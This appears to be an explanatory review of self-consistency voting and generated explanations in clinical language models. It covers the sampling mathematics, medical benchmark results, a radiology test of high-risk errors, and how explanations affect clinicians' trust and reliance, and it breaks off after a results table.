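# Self-consistency prompting and generated explanations in clinical language models: effects on errors and on clinicians' trust

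## Clinical language models, their errors, and the two proposed remedies

A large language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Clinical language models are those that doctors, patients or hospitals use for medical questions, such as what might explain a set of symptoms, which test to order next, or whether two drugs interact. Some are general-purpose systems, such as OpenAI's GPT series, while others, such as Google's MedGemma, have had extra training on medical material. All of them make mistakes, and they write wrong answers in the same fluent, orderly prose as right ones, so the style does little to help readers spot errors.

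Researchers commonly propose two remedies. The first, self-consistency, is to draw several answers to the same question from the model and return the most common one. The second is to have the model explain its answer in plain language, so that a clinician can check the reasoning before acting on the answer.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process. A model working this way can write a sentence about a drug dose that is likely but false. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (2025) traces hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements, to this procedure, and sets the clinical goal as reducing the risk because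 it cannot be expected to disappear.

The model usually picks each continuation at random, weighted by probability. If three continuations of "The most likely diagnosis is" have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the model will pick one of the two less likely ones in about four of ten runs. Everything it writes afterwards depends on the words already there, so a single early pick can change the answer's conclusion.

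A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i* and *T* the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

At a temperature of 1, the three continuations keep their probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At 0.5 they become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at 2 they flatten to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As the temperature approaches 0, the model takes the highest-scoring token every time. It then gives the same answer on every run, even if that answer is wrong.

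The choice of temperature depends on the purpose. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested fourteen models on medical questions at temperature 0. Voting needs some variety among the answers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, drew eight answers to each problem at a temperature of 0.6.

Many models write out reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. The model computes its answer partly from these steps, so they can help with problems that need several inferences, but they also add points where chance can affect the answer. Users once had to ask for these steps. Nananukul and Kejriwal note that developers now train current models to write them unprompted, and models trained this way are called reasoning models. A sample is one complete answer, including its reasoning, drawn at random for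 a given question.

### Exam questions and free-text diagnosis

Most published accuracy figures for medical models come from three sets of questions. MedQA uses questions from the United States medical licensing examination, each with a short description of a patient and four or five possible answers. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a 65-year-old man with high blood pressure has a heart murmur, and the model must choose which of five changes in the heart explains it. MedMCQA has more than 194,000 questions from Indian medical entrance examinations, typically about a single fact. In PubMedQA, the model reads the abstract of a published study and answers that study's research question with yes, no or maybe.

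The table compares the 2022 scores of Google's Flan-PaLM, from Singhal and colleagues, with the best 2026 scores and the human-expert figures from Nananukul and Kejriwal.

| Benchmark | Flan-PaLM, 2022 | Best model, 2026 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.6% | 94.7% | 87.0% |
| MedMCQA | 57.6% | 83.8% | 90.0% |
| PubMedQA | 79.0% | 81.6% | 78.0% |

These scores depend heavily on the multiple-choice format, which gives models a list of options that a real consultation does not. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the answer choices from twelve models and had a separate model grade the free-text replies. The two models with specialised medical training lost the most. Some of the fall probably comes from questions that depend on their answer choices. For example, a question about which of four ultrasound findings most often accompanies an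 abnormal chromosome count hardly has a single answer without those options.

Familiarity with the questions also inflates the scores, though by less. The strongest models could reconstruct about a quarter of the hidden questions from the answer choices alone, which suggests that those questions were in their training data. Models scored 7.4 percentage points higher on average on questions they could reconstruct. But for every model, the largest group of questions was those it answered correctly and could not reconstruct, so memorization does not account for most of the result.

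Free-text diagnosis is closer to clinical work. The model reads a case and must name the disease itself. In harder versions, it starts with little more than the patient's complaint and must ask questions and order tests. A grader then compares its conclusion with the known diagnosis.

A model that answers exam questions correctly may still be unsafe in patient care. Exam questions supply the history, the relevant findings and a list of options that includes the correct answer, and the scoring counts a harmless mistake the same as a fatal one. Flan-PaLM beat all earlier models on the multiple-choice sets, yet reviewers recruited by Singhal and colleagues rated 29.7% of its long answers to consumers' questions as potentially harmful, compared with 6.5% of clinicians' answers. That model is four years old, and its successors do much better, but recent models still have a different weakness.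 According to HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026), Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues found models accurate on the final diagnosis but poorer at the differential diagnosis, the list of diseases that could still explain the findings. Doctors need that list early because it determines which dangerous possibilities they test for.

### Stray errors and repeated errors

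In an invented case, a 62-year-old man with long-standing high blood pressure arrives at an emergency department with sudden, severe chest pain that spreads to his back. His blood pressure is 170/95 in the right arm and 135/80 in the left. The electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, shows minor changes that fit several conditions. The four diagnoses under consideration are a heart attack, a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung), pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart) and an aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery). The correct diagnosis is aortic dissection, as both the back pain and the difference in blood pressure between the arms suggest. Mistaking it for a heart attack is dangerous because the clot-dissolving drugs that can save a heart attack patient can kill someone with a torn aorta.

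Suppose a hospital draws ten samples from a model. Seven give aortic dissection, the correct diagnosis, and the other three give one each of the remaining diagnoses. These three are stray errors, which appear in only some samples of the same question. A hospital that took a single sample would be wrong three times in ten, but a majority vote across these ten samples returns the correct diagnosis.

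A different model might give heart attack nine times and dissection once, perhaps because most of its training text links chest pain in men of this age to the heart. This is a repeated error, a wrong answer that the model gives in most or all samples. The vote selects heart attack even though one sample was correct. Agreement, the share of samples that give the most common answer, is 90% here, but was only 70% when the vote produced the correct answer.

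Both kinds of error occur in real models. Farquhar and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe a model that, given identical instructions, sometimes named the correct target of the drug sotorasib and sometimes a closely related wrong one. They call such arbitrary errors confabulations and distinguish them from consistent errors, which can arise when the training data contain a common misconception or when the model's reasoning fails systematically. Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found that errors repeated across samples stay as frequent, or become more frequent, as models grow. According to Althoubi, majority voting discards wrong answers that scatter over many values but selects a wrong answer when they gather on one value.

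### Explanations, trust and reliance

The model that diagnosed a heart attack also writes an explanation. According to the explanation, the patient's age, his blood pressure and the changes on the electrocardiogram make a heart attack most likely, and a difference between the arms is common in older people and has no diagnostic value here.

Correctness is whether the statements in an explanation are medically and factually true. The remark about the arms is false in this setting, and the patient's life depends on that point. The rest is reasonable enough. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to its reader, so it varies from reader to reader. A tired junior doctor may find this one persuasive because it cites the patient's own findings and deals with the awkward one, while a vascular surgeon would object at once.

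An explanation is faithful if it reports what determined the model's answer. Suppose that the nurse's intake note contained the words "probable heart attack", that the explanation never mentions the note, and that the model's answer changes to aortic dissection when someone deletes those words. The explanation would then be unfaithful, even if all its medical claims were correct. Conversely, if the false remark about the arms did determine the answer, an explanation containing that remark would be faithful but incorrect. A doctor can check correctness against her own knowledge or a reference work, but testing faithfulness requires changing the input and seeing what happens to the answer.

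A doctor's trust in the model is her confidence in it, which researchers can ask about in a questionnaire. This is different from reliance, which means acting on the model's advice. One doctor may rate the model highly and still order a scan of the aorta before giving any drug. Another may say he has serious doubts about the model but give the clot-dissolving drug anyway because the waiting room is full. Only the second doctor has relied on the model and put his patient in danger.

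Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. A doctor who notices the difference between the arms but sets it aside because the model's answer was heart attack shows automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it. A doctor who dismisses a correct warning of dissection relies on the model too little. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of studies of physicians using AI, describes two patterns of use. A clinician whose reliance is calibrated thinks of possible diagnoses first, then weighs the system's answer with the other evidence and looks into any disagreement. A clinician whose reliance is uncalibrated anchors on the system's answer from the start and defers to it when her own judgment conflicts with it. Sánchez presents these patterns as the ends of a continuum, not as observed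 types of doctor.

The case also shows how the two remedies should work together. Voting should remove stray errors without any effort from the clinician, though it requires several samples per question. Explanations should help the clinician catch the errors that remain. For example, nine out of ten samples may agree on a heart attack, but a clinician who sees that the explanation dismisses the arm readings has a chance to question the diagnosis. The scheme fails when the model repeats an error and gives a plausible explanation for it, because the vote then selects the wrong answer and the explanation makes it more convincing.

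### What current systems can do

Medical AI is now tested on more than exam questions. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a paper in *Science* on MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates several AI agents as a kind of medical panel. The agents question a simulated patient, order tests and revise the diagnosis as results arrive. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system reached the expected diagnosis 83% of the time. Physicians reached it in 36% of cases with textbooks and online references and in 22% without, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

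The physicians were generalists working alone, whereas in practice cases this hard usually go to specialists or teams. The simulation also had no patients whose health could improve or decline. Much of the system's accuracy comes from the underlying models. In a Ukrainian news report whose title translates as *Microsoft says its artificial intelligence surpasses doctors' diagnosis in complex cases*, Sizov (2026) writes that OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 78.9% accuracy on the hard cases with a short, simple prompt and no panel. The panel added about four points. It raised the newer GPT-5.5's accuracy far more, from 72% to almost 87%, but made no difference on the emergency cases.

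Evidence from real patients is more limited but similar. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors in a study based partly on the records of patients already treated in an emergency department. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study in which the chatbot held live conversations with patients while physicians watched every exchange. The physicians never had to stop a conversation under the safety rules set beforehand, but they corrected the chatbot or added something in up to six conversations. All the patients came from one hospital, and the study had no comparison group.

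Accuracy at this level changes how a doctor should rely on a model, because overruling it can add more errors than it removes. Suppose a doctor corrects half of a model's wrong answers and mistakenly overturns one in ten of its right ones. If the model is right in 50 cases out of 100, she corrects 25, spoils 5 and finishes with 70 right. If it is right in 83, she corrects eight or nine and spoils about eight, so the total barely changes. If it is right in 92, she corrects four and spoils about nine, which leaves about 87 right, and the patients would have done better had she accepted every answer.

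Doctors leave much of a strong model's accuracy unused. In the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning that Sánchez found, GPT-4 alone scored 92%, physicians with access to it scored 76%, and physicians without it scored 74%. This was a single trial on written cases with a model that is now old, but it shows that access to an accurate model does not by itself lead to good decisions. An explanation that made doctors warier of every answer would help them with a model that is right half the time and hurt them with one that is right 92% of the time. To be useful with current systems, an explanation has to make doctors warier of wrong answers in particular.

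## How self-consistency works: sampling, extracting answers and voting

Wang, Wei and colleagues developed self-consistency for arithmetic, not medicine, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). At the time, a model usually wrote a single chain of thought at temperature 0, which is called greedy decoding, and gave one answer. Self-consistency instead samples many chains and takes a vote on their answers. The researchers reasoned that there are usually several ways to reach the one correct answer to a hard problem, whereas faulty chains tend to reach different answers.

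### The procedure

1. Give the model the question and have it reason before answering. Wang and colleagues placed eight worked examples ahead of each arithmetic question to show the model how. A reasoning model needs no such examples.
2. Draw *N* samples at a temperature above zero. They drew 40, at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7 depending on the model.
3. Extract the final answer from each sample. Their worked examples led the model to finish with "The answer is", so a short program could read off the number that followed.
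4. Discard the reasoning.
5. Return the most common answer.

If *a*ᵢ is the final answer of sample *i*, the answer returned is

*â* = arg maxₐ Σᵢ 1[*a*ᵢ = *a*], with *i* running from 1 to *N*

The term in brackets equals 1 when sample *i* gave answer *a* and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the votes for *a*, and "arg max" picks the answer with the most votes. The winner needs more votes than any other answer but not more than half, although most papers call this a majority vote. A common rule for ties is to take the answer that appeared first.

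One of the original test questions is to find the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bicycle trip, one after 20 miles and the other 15 miles before the end. With greedy decoding, the model subtracted 20 from 60, left out the last 15 miles and answered 40. One sample subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20 from 45. Both samples gave the correct answer, 25, and they count as two votes for it regardless of the reasoning behind them.

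Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each sample's vote by the probability the model assigned to it. This made almost no difference, because the probabilities were about equal for right and wrong samples. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) got better results by having the model judge each of its own answers and weighting the vote by the probability it gave to "correct". On mathematics and general reasoning questions, ten weighted samples did as well as about nineteen unweighted ones. The judgments were only moderately good, scoring a right answer above a wrong answer to the same question 62% of the time.

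### The original gains and the cost

The two strongest models in the original tests gained most on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Google's PaLM went from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4% with a vote over 40 sampled answers, and a version of GPT-3 went from 60.1% to 78.0%. A much weaker model, UL2, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%. These results made the method popular, but the models are now obsolete, and arithmetic was probably never a good guide to medicine. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, voting raised PaLM's score only from 79.0% to 80.7%. Many medical exam questions also depend on recalling a fact, and drawing more samples does not supply facts missing from the model's training.

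The computation needed to generate text grows in proportion to the number of samples. If each chain of thought runs to 1,000 tokens, a 40-sample vote generates 40,000 tokens to return one answer, and reasoning models often write far longer chains. Wang and colleagues advised starting with five or ten samples, which captured most of the gain in their tests. The delay need not grow, because the samples are independent and can run in parallel. *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that assigns billing codes to doctors' visits this way, with several simultaneous runs and a vote on each element of the code. The developers wanted stability, because identical notes did not always produce identical codes.

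### Why a vote can beat a single sample

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample independently has a 60% chance of being right. A majority vote over five samples is right when at least three of them are right. The chances of exactly three, four and five right samples are 34.6%, 25.9% and 7.8%, which add up to 68%. A vote over eleven samples is right 75% of the time, and Taubenfeld and colleagues calculate that reaching 90% takes about 40 samples.

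By the same arithmetic, voting makes a model that is usually wrong less accurate. If each sample has a 40% chance of being right, the majority answer is right only 32% of the time with five samples and 25% with eleven.

With more than two options, the right answer can win with less than half the votes. For the man with the torn aorta, suppose each sample has a 40% chance of naming aortic dissection and a 20% chance of naming each of the three wrong diagnoses. Because the errors are split three ways, a vote among eleven samples is right 63% of the time. If heart attack instead has a 50% chance and the other two wrong diagnoses have 5% each, the vote is right only 36% of the time, less often than a single sample. The table gives the results for all four situations, with ties broken at random.

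| Chance of each answer in one sample | 1 sample | 5 votes | 11 votes | Very many votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 60%, one wrong answer 40% | 60% | 68% | 75% | near 100% |
| Right 40%, one wrong answer 60% | 40% | 32% | 25% | near 0% |
| Right 40%, three wrong answers 20% each | 40% | 51% | 63% | near 100% |
| Right 40%, wrong answers 50%, 5% and 5% | 40% | 40% | 36% | near 0% |

Single-sample accuracy is the same in the last three rows, so a hospital cannot use it to predict whether voting will help on a given question. That depends on whether any wrong answer is more common than the right one. Voting suits arithmetic because a mistake can produce almost any number. A four-option exam question has only three wrong answers, so mistakes are more likely to concentrate on one of them.

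### What more votes can reveal

Majority voting over samples from a language model differs from the textbook case of a jury, in which each juror brings separate knowledge and may notice what the others missed. The samples are independent in the sense that chance in one does not affect the next, but they all come from the same model and the same set of probabilities. Drawing more samples measures those probabilities more precisely but adds no medical knowledge.

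Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the vote settles on the model's most probable answer as the number of samples grows, because each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability under the model. In the long run, accuracy over a set of questions therefore cannot exceed the share of questions on which the model's most probable answer is correct. On the remaining questions, more samples make the wrong result more certain, which *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) calls "backfire".

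The speed at which the vote settles depends on how far the most probable answer leads the next one. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) derives a guarantee. If the lead is γ and there are *m* possible answers, *N* samples return the most probable answer with a probability of at least

1 − (*m* − 1) exp(−*N*γ² / 2)

If there are four possible answers and the model's most probable answer leads the runner-up by 0.2 in probability, 200 samples guarantee about a 94% chance that it wins the vote. Halving the lead to 0.1 quadruples the number of samples needed, to 800. The guarantee is conservative, and votes usually settle with far fewer samples, but when the model gives two diagnoses nearly equal probabilities, a vote of ten samples can easily go either way.

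Bay and Yearick also measured the limit on 500 competition mathematics problems, using 256 answers to each from a small Llama model. A single sample was right about 27% of the time. The vote reached 45% accuracy by about 64 samples and then barely changed. The correct answer held more than half the votes on only 20% of the problems, so most of the vote's successes depended on the wrong answers being scattered, as in the third row of the table. At least one sample was correct for 88% of the problems, which means that on roughly four problems in ten the correct answer appeared but lost the vote. Recovering those answers requires another way to recognise a correct one. A computer can check some mathematical answers, but checking a diagnosis usually requires a test result or a clinician.

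### Voting on diagnoses in free text

Counting votes is simple when the answers are numbers or option letters. In free text, one sample may give "heart attack", another "acute myocardial infarction" and a third "acute MI". A program that compares only the wording would count these as three answers with one vote each, so a voting system for free-text diagnoses must first decide which answers mean the same thing.

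In *EvidenceRL*, Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026) built such a system to work through the records of intensive care patients with heart disease. The paper is mainly about a training method, and voting is one of the alternatives they compared it with.

1. The model writes ten samples at a temperature of 0.9. Each sample lists five diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a paragraph of reasoning for each.
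2. A program collects the names of the diagnoses, up to 50 per patient.
3. A second model, BioLORD-2023, turns each name into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers arranged so that names with similar medical meanings get similar lists.
4. The program takes the names in order of frequency, starting with the most common. It adds each name to the first existing cluster whose average embedding is similar enough, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 (identical directions score 1). If no cluster qualifies, the name starts a new one.
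5. The program ranks the clusters by a score equal to 100 times the number of samples that contain the diagnosis, minus the diagnosis's average position in those samples.
6. For each of the top five clusters, the program selects one paragraph of reasoning to show.

The scoring rule gives 100 points for an extra vote but only four for moving from fifth place to first, so position only breaks ties. Suppose that eight of ten samples put myocardial infarction first and the other two leave it out, while nine put atrial fibrillation fifth. Myocardial infarction scores 799 and atrial fibrillation scores 895, so atrial fibrillation tops the final list even though no sample ranked it above fifth. The rule rewards diagnoses that the model includes consistently. Because every sample must list five, these can include common background conditions that are not the reason the patient is ill.

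Other voting rules use the rankings more fully. *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models* (2025) has the model rank several answers in each sample, then combines the rankings with methods borrowed from elections. One of these, the Borda count, gives an answer more points the higher it ranks. In the example, with five points for first place and one for fifth, myocardial infarction would get 40 points and atrial fibrillation 9.

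Clustering can also go wrong by separating synonyms for the same diagnosis. Tamo and colleagues also used the same embeddings, at a looser threshold of 0.80, to match predicted diagnoses with correct ones, and compared the results with a language model's judgments. The language model accepted 98% of the matches that the embeddings found, but the embeddings found only 58% of the matches that the language model accepted. Voting uses a stricter threshold of 0.85, so it probably treats many pairs of synonyms as different diagnoses. This splits their votes and can let a diagnosis with more uniform wording win. These weaknesses may partly explain why voting lowered diagnostic accuracy for seven of the eight models in the study.

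A language model can do the grouping instead. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of how details about patients' religion and sexual orientation affect medical answers, used GPT-5-mini to group free-text answers by their core clinical idea. The study did this to measure how widely the answers spread, but the same step would work for voting. GPT-5-mini was instructed to group two answers together if they recommended the same drug or class of drug. That is sensible for deciding what kind of treatment a patient needs, but too coarse for deciding what to prescribe. *Calibrated?* acknowledges that no grouping is correct for every purpose, and the level of detail can decide which answer wins. Suppose a model answers "pneumonia" in four samples, "heart failure with preserved ejection fraction" in three and "heart failure with reduced ejection fraction" in three. Pneumonia wins if the two types of heart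 failure are counted separately, but heart failure wins if they are counted together.

### Letting a model choose the most consistent response

Universal self-consistency replaces extraction, grouping and counting with one further prompt. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, put all the sampled responses into this prompt and asked the same model to "select the most consistent response based on majority consensus". The model replies with the number of a response, and the system returns that response in full.

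Universal self-consistency did about as well as ordinary voting on tasks where both can be used. On GSM8K, with eight samples from PaLM 2, it scored 90.2% and ordinary voting scored 90.4%, compared with 85.7% for greedy decoding. It also worked on tasks where matching answers cannot be counted. On TruthfulQA, a set of open questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose from 62.1% to 67.7%. In one example, where the answers were lists and no two matched, the model chose the list whose items appeared most often in the others. This is roughly what a doctor would want from ten overlapping lists of possible diagnoses, although none of the tests was medical.

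The model's selection only approximates a count. Accuracy on GSM8K fell when the number of responses rose from eight to sixteen, which Chen and colleagues attributed to the longer prompt and the model's imperfect counting. The prompt must also hold every response, which limits the number of samples, and selecting a response takes an extra call to the model. For a hospital, a bigger drawback is that the method returns no vote count. A response that all eight samples support looks the same as one that three support, so a clinician cannot see how much the samples disagreed.

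Some systems combine these approaches. *Enhancing Reasoning Accuracy in Large Language Models During Inference Time* (2026) describes one that draws six samples and uses a model at a temperature of 0.1 to extract the final answer from each. Another model receives only those short answers and picks the most consistent one. This keeps the selecting model's prompt short, and "2" and "two" count as the same answer. But each added model can make mistakes, and an extraction error changes a vote without being visible in the result.

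### Which explanation to show

Each vote for an answer comes with its own explanation. If seven of ten samples name aortic dissection, there are seven explanations for that diagnosis. One may be based on the difference in blood pressure between the arms, another on the back pain, and a third on a scan that nobody performed. The 70% agreement applies only to the diagnosis, because the procedure discards the explanations before counting the votes.

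Even a correct winning answer can come with false reasoning. When Wang and colleagues asked PaLM whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States, one sample correctly answered no but cited wrong population figures. Medical explanations may also differ widely when the answers match. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) compared six models in pairs on clinical questions. Two models gave the same answer 81% of the time on average, but only about 9% of the clinical concepts cited by either model appeared in both explanations. Samples from a single model are probably more alike, but their agreement on a diagnosis still should not be taken as agreement on the reasons for it.

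Someone therefore has to choose which explanation the clinician will read. Tamo and colleagues' system takes the samples that ranked the diagnosis first or second and shows the longest paragraph among them, but a case study in the same paper describes the paragraph as coming from the highest-ranked sample. Neither rule checks whether the paragraph is true. A longer paragraph may cite more of the patient's findings, but it can also contain more errors, and readers may find it more convincing merely because it is detailed. *Reasoning Aware Self-Consistency* (2024) scores the quality of each chain of thought and keeps the highest-scoring one, so the result depends on how well the score reflects medical accuracy.

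Another option is to write a new explanation. In *Answering Questions by Meta-Reasoning over Multiple Chains of Thought*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) objected that voting discards useful facts and leaves no single chain that accounts for the answer. They gave five chains to a further model, which picked out the relevant facts and wrote one explanation and one answer. When the question was whether the film director Brad Peyton needed to know about seismology, most chains ended in "no". The further model combined a definition of seismology from one chain with the fact, from another, that Peyton directed *San Andreas*, a film about an earthquake, and correctly answered "yes". The approach beat voting on all seven sets of questions, by up to 5.7 percentage points, and the researchers rated more than 82% of its explanations as high quality. However, it is no longer a vote, because the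 further model can give an answer other than the most common one, and a clinician would still have to check the new explanation, since it is also generated.

A paragraph from one of the winning samples describes, at best, how that sample reached its answer, but the system returned the diagnosis because seven of the ten samples gave it. A clinician who reads only the paragraph learns nothing about the vote count or the three samples that gave a different answer.

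## What voting has done for medical accuracy and safety

In 2022, Wang and colleagues introduced voting for arithmetic, and researchers also applied it to medical exam questions, where it raised one exam score by seven percentage points. More recent tests on stronger models have found gains of less than one percentage point. When researchers counted dangerous mistakes separately, they found that voting corrected almost none of them.

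### The first medical results

Singhal and colleagues tried three ways of getting multiple-choice answers from Flan-PaLM. In the first, the prompt contained a few sample questions with their answers, and the model answered directly. In the second, the sample questions also came with step-by-step reasoning, which the researchers had written with clinicians, and the model reasoned before answering. In the third, the model produced 11 chains of thought for each question, and the researchers took the most common answer.

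| Benchmark | Direct answer | One chain of thought | Vote over 11 chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 60.3% | 60.3% | 67.6% |
| MedMCQA | 56.5% | 53.6% | 57.6% |
| PubMedQA | 79.0% | 77.2% | 75.2% |

On MedQA, reasoning alone made no difference to accuracy, but voting added 7.3 points, or about 93 more correct answers out of 1,273 questions. On MedMCQA, a single chain of thought scored lower than a direct answer. Voting added four points to that lower score, for a net gain of 1.1 points over the direct answer.

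Voting did worse on PubMedQA than either a single chain of thought or a direct answer, which surprised the researchers. The test has 500 questions, so the two-point gap between a single chain and voting is ten questions and could be chance. The 19-question drop from direct answers to voting is harder to attribute to chance. One possible reason for the drop is that the abstract in each question already contains the evidence, so a chain of thought mostly adds opportunities to depart from a plain reading of it. The 79.0% usually quoted for Flan-PaLM on PubMedQA therefore comes from direct answers, while its MedQA and MedMCQA scores come from voting.

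Med-PaLM, from the same paper, is Flan-PaLM with a learned prefix, a set of numbers placed before every prompt. The researchers tuned the prefix on 40 example questions and answers from clinicians to improve the model's long answers to patients' questions. This small amount of extra training produced the paper's largest safety improvement, cutting the share of those answers that reviewers rated as potentially harmful from 29.7% to 5.8%, slightly below the rate for clinicians' own answers. Voting played no part, because the model wrote each long answer once, at temperature 0.

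### Ensemble refinement in Med-PaLM 2

In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023) describe ensemble refinement, a procedure they built for Google's next medical model, Med-PaLM 2. They designed it to use the reasoning that a simple vote discards.

1. The model writes 11 explanations, each with an answer, at a temperature above zero.
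2. A new prompt presents the question again together with all 11 explanations, and the model writes a refined explanation and answer.
3. The model repeats the second step until it has 33 refined answers.
4. The most common of the 33 answers wins.

The second step resembles the approach of Yoran and colleagues, in which another model produces one answer from several reasoning chains, but here a vote follows. In principle, if only one of the 11 explanations accounts for a finding, the model can adopt that explanation's answer even if it was in the minority. But all 33 final votes are based on the same 11 drafts, so a mistake repeated across the drafts can affect every vote.

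Med-PaLM 2 scored up to 86.5% on MedQA, compared with 67.2% for Med-PaLM. Ensemble refinement can account for only part of that 19-point gain, because Med-PaLM 2 also had a stronger underlying model and far more medical training. The paper lists 86.1% for the base version of OpenAI's GPT-4, which had no special medical training. Because ensemble refinement took 44 calls to the model per question, the researchers used it only on multiple-choice questions.

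### Medprompt and shuffled answer options

In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), Nori, Lee and colleagues at Microsoft tried to beat Med-PaLM 2 with a general-purpose model and fewer model calls. They left GPT-4 unchanged and combined three prompting techniques into a method called Medprompt.

The first technique chooses worked examples to suit each question. A program converts the question into an embedding, finds the training questions with the most similar embeddings, and puts those into the prompt. The second uses GPT-4 to write the reasoning for the worked examples, where Google had used clinicians. The third, choice-shuffle ensembling, puts the question to the model several times with the answer options in a different order each time, then takes a vote among the answers.

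Shuffling the answer options between samples can counter a model's bias towards whichever option comes first, which ordinary self-consistency does not address. Suppose a model has this bias and gives aortic dissection and heart attack nearly equal probabilities. If heart attack is always listed first, it will win the vote however many samples the hospital draws. If the order changes so that each diagnosis comes first equally often, even a slight preference for dissection on medical grounds can decide the result. Shuffling makes some consistent errors vary between samples, so a vote can remove them. It does not help when a model favours heart attack regardless of its position in the list.

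With Medprompt, GPT-4 became the first system to score above 90% on MedQA. It scored nine points higher than with a simple prompt and made 27% fewer errors than the best specialist model. It also set records on all nine medical question sets the researchers tried, with roughly a tenth as many calls per question as Med-PaLM 2. To guard against tuning the prompts to the test, the researchers set aside a fifth of each question set until the end, and accuracy on those questions was slightly higher than on the rest. The nine-point gain can't be credited to voting alone, because it came from three techniques combined, two of which change the model's input.

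### Smaller gains on stronger models

In *Reasoning with large language models for medical question answering*, Lucas, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared self-consistency with their own method, ensemble reasoning, which refines the model's reasoning over repeated rounds. They used sample questions from the three stages of the United States medical licensing exam (Steps 1, 2 and 3). The table gives ensemble reasoning's gain over self-consistency in percentage points.

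| Model | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.44 | 4.00 | 2.54 |
| Med42-70B | 2.3 | 5.00 | 4.15 |

For the stronger GPT-4 Turbo, the results were mixed, with a gain of 1.15 points on Step 1. The three Step 1 gains (1.15, 2.3 and 3.44) are almost exactly in the ratio of one to two to three, which suggests that they represent one, two and three additional correct answers. Differences that small are weak evidence of which method is better. Lucas and colleagues recommend ensemble reasoning mainly for weaker models, although it made the answers of all three models more consistent.

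Reasoning models can use extra computation to reason longer within a single answer instead of sampling several. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024), Microsoft's follow-up to Medprompt, included prompts meant to lengthen the answers of OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. One prompt told the model to take as much time as it needed and said the user would be "very sad" about a hasty mistake, which led the model to write more reasoning before it answered. Longer reasoning uses more tokens, as extra samples do, but it also lets the model correct earlier steps, which it can't do across samples generated separately.

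### A test that counted harmful errors

An accuracy score counts all wrong answers equally, so voting could make a model safer without making it much more accurate. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, using 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. The questions describe scans in words, so the models did not have to read images.

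Before any model answered, a radiologist reviewed all 865 answer options and marked 289 as high-risk, meaning that they could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or serious mismanagement if a doctor acted on them. In one question, a newborn girl has an underdeveloped right lung and an abnormal vessel running towards the base of the heart. The correct diagnosis is scimitar syndrome, in which a vein from the lung drains to the wrong place. Two of the wrong options are high-risk because each would lead to a different operation or an urgent surgical assessment. The third is not high-risk, because it names an overlapping condition that would not change the treatment.

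A second radiologist, who had not seen the first radiologist's labels, agreed with 269 of the 289 high-risk labels but marked 69% of all options as high-risk, compared with the first radiologist's 33%. The absolute rates of harmful error therefore depend on who did the labelling. Comparisons between methods are more dependable because every method was scored against the same labels.

Wind and colleagues tested voting on eight models, comparing one answer at temperature 0 with a vote over 20 samples at temperature 0.7. To save computation, they drew only five samples from DeepSeek-V3.2 and three from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the averages for three versions of the prompt.

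| Contents of the prompt | Accuracy, one answer | Accuracy, vote | High-risk errors, one answer | High-risk errors, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 79.3% | 80.0% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Question and retrieved reference articles | 80.8% | 81.2% | 7.4% | 6.9% |
| Question and clinician-written evidence, plus one distracting sentence | 94.5% | 94.6% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

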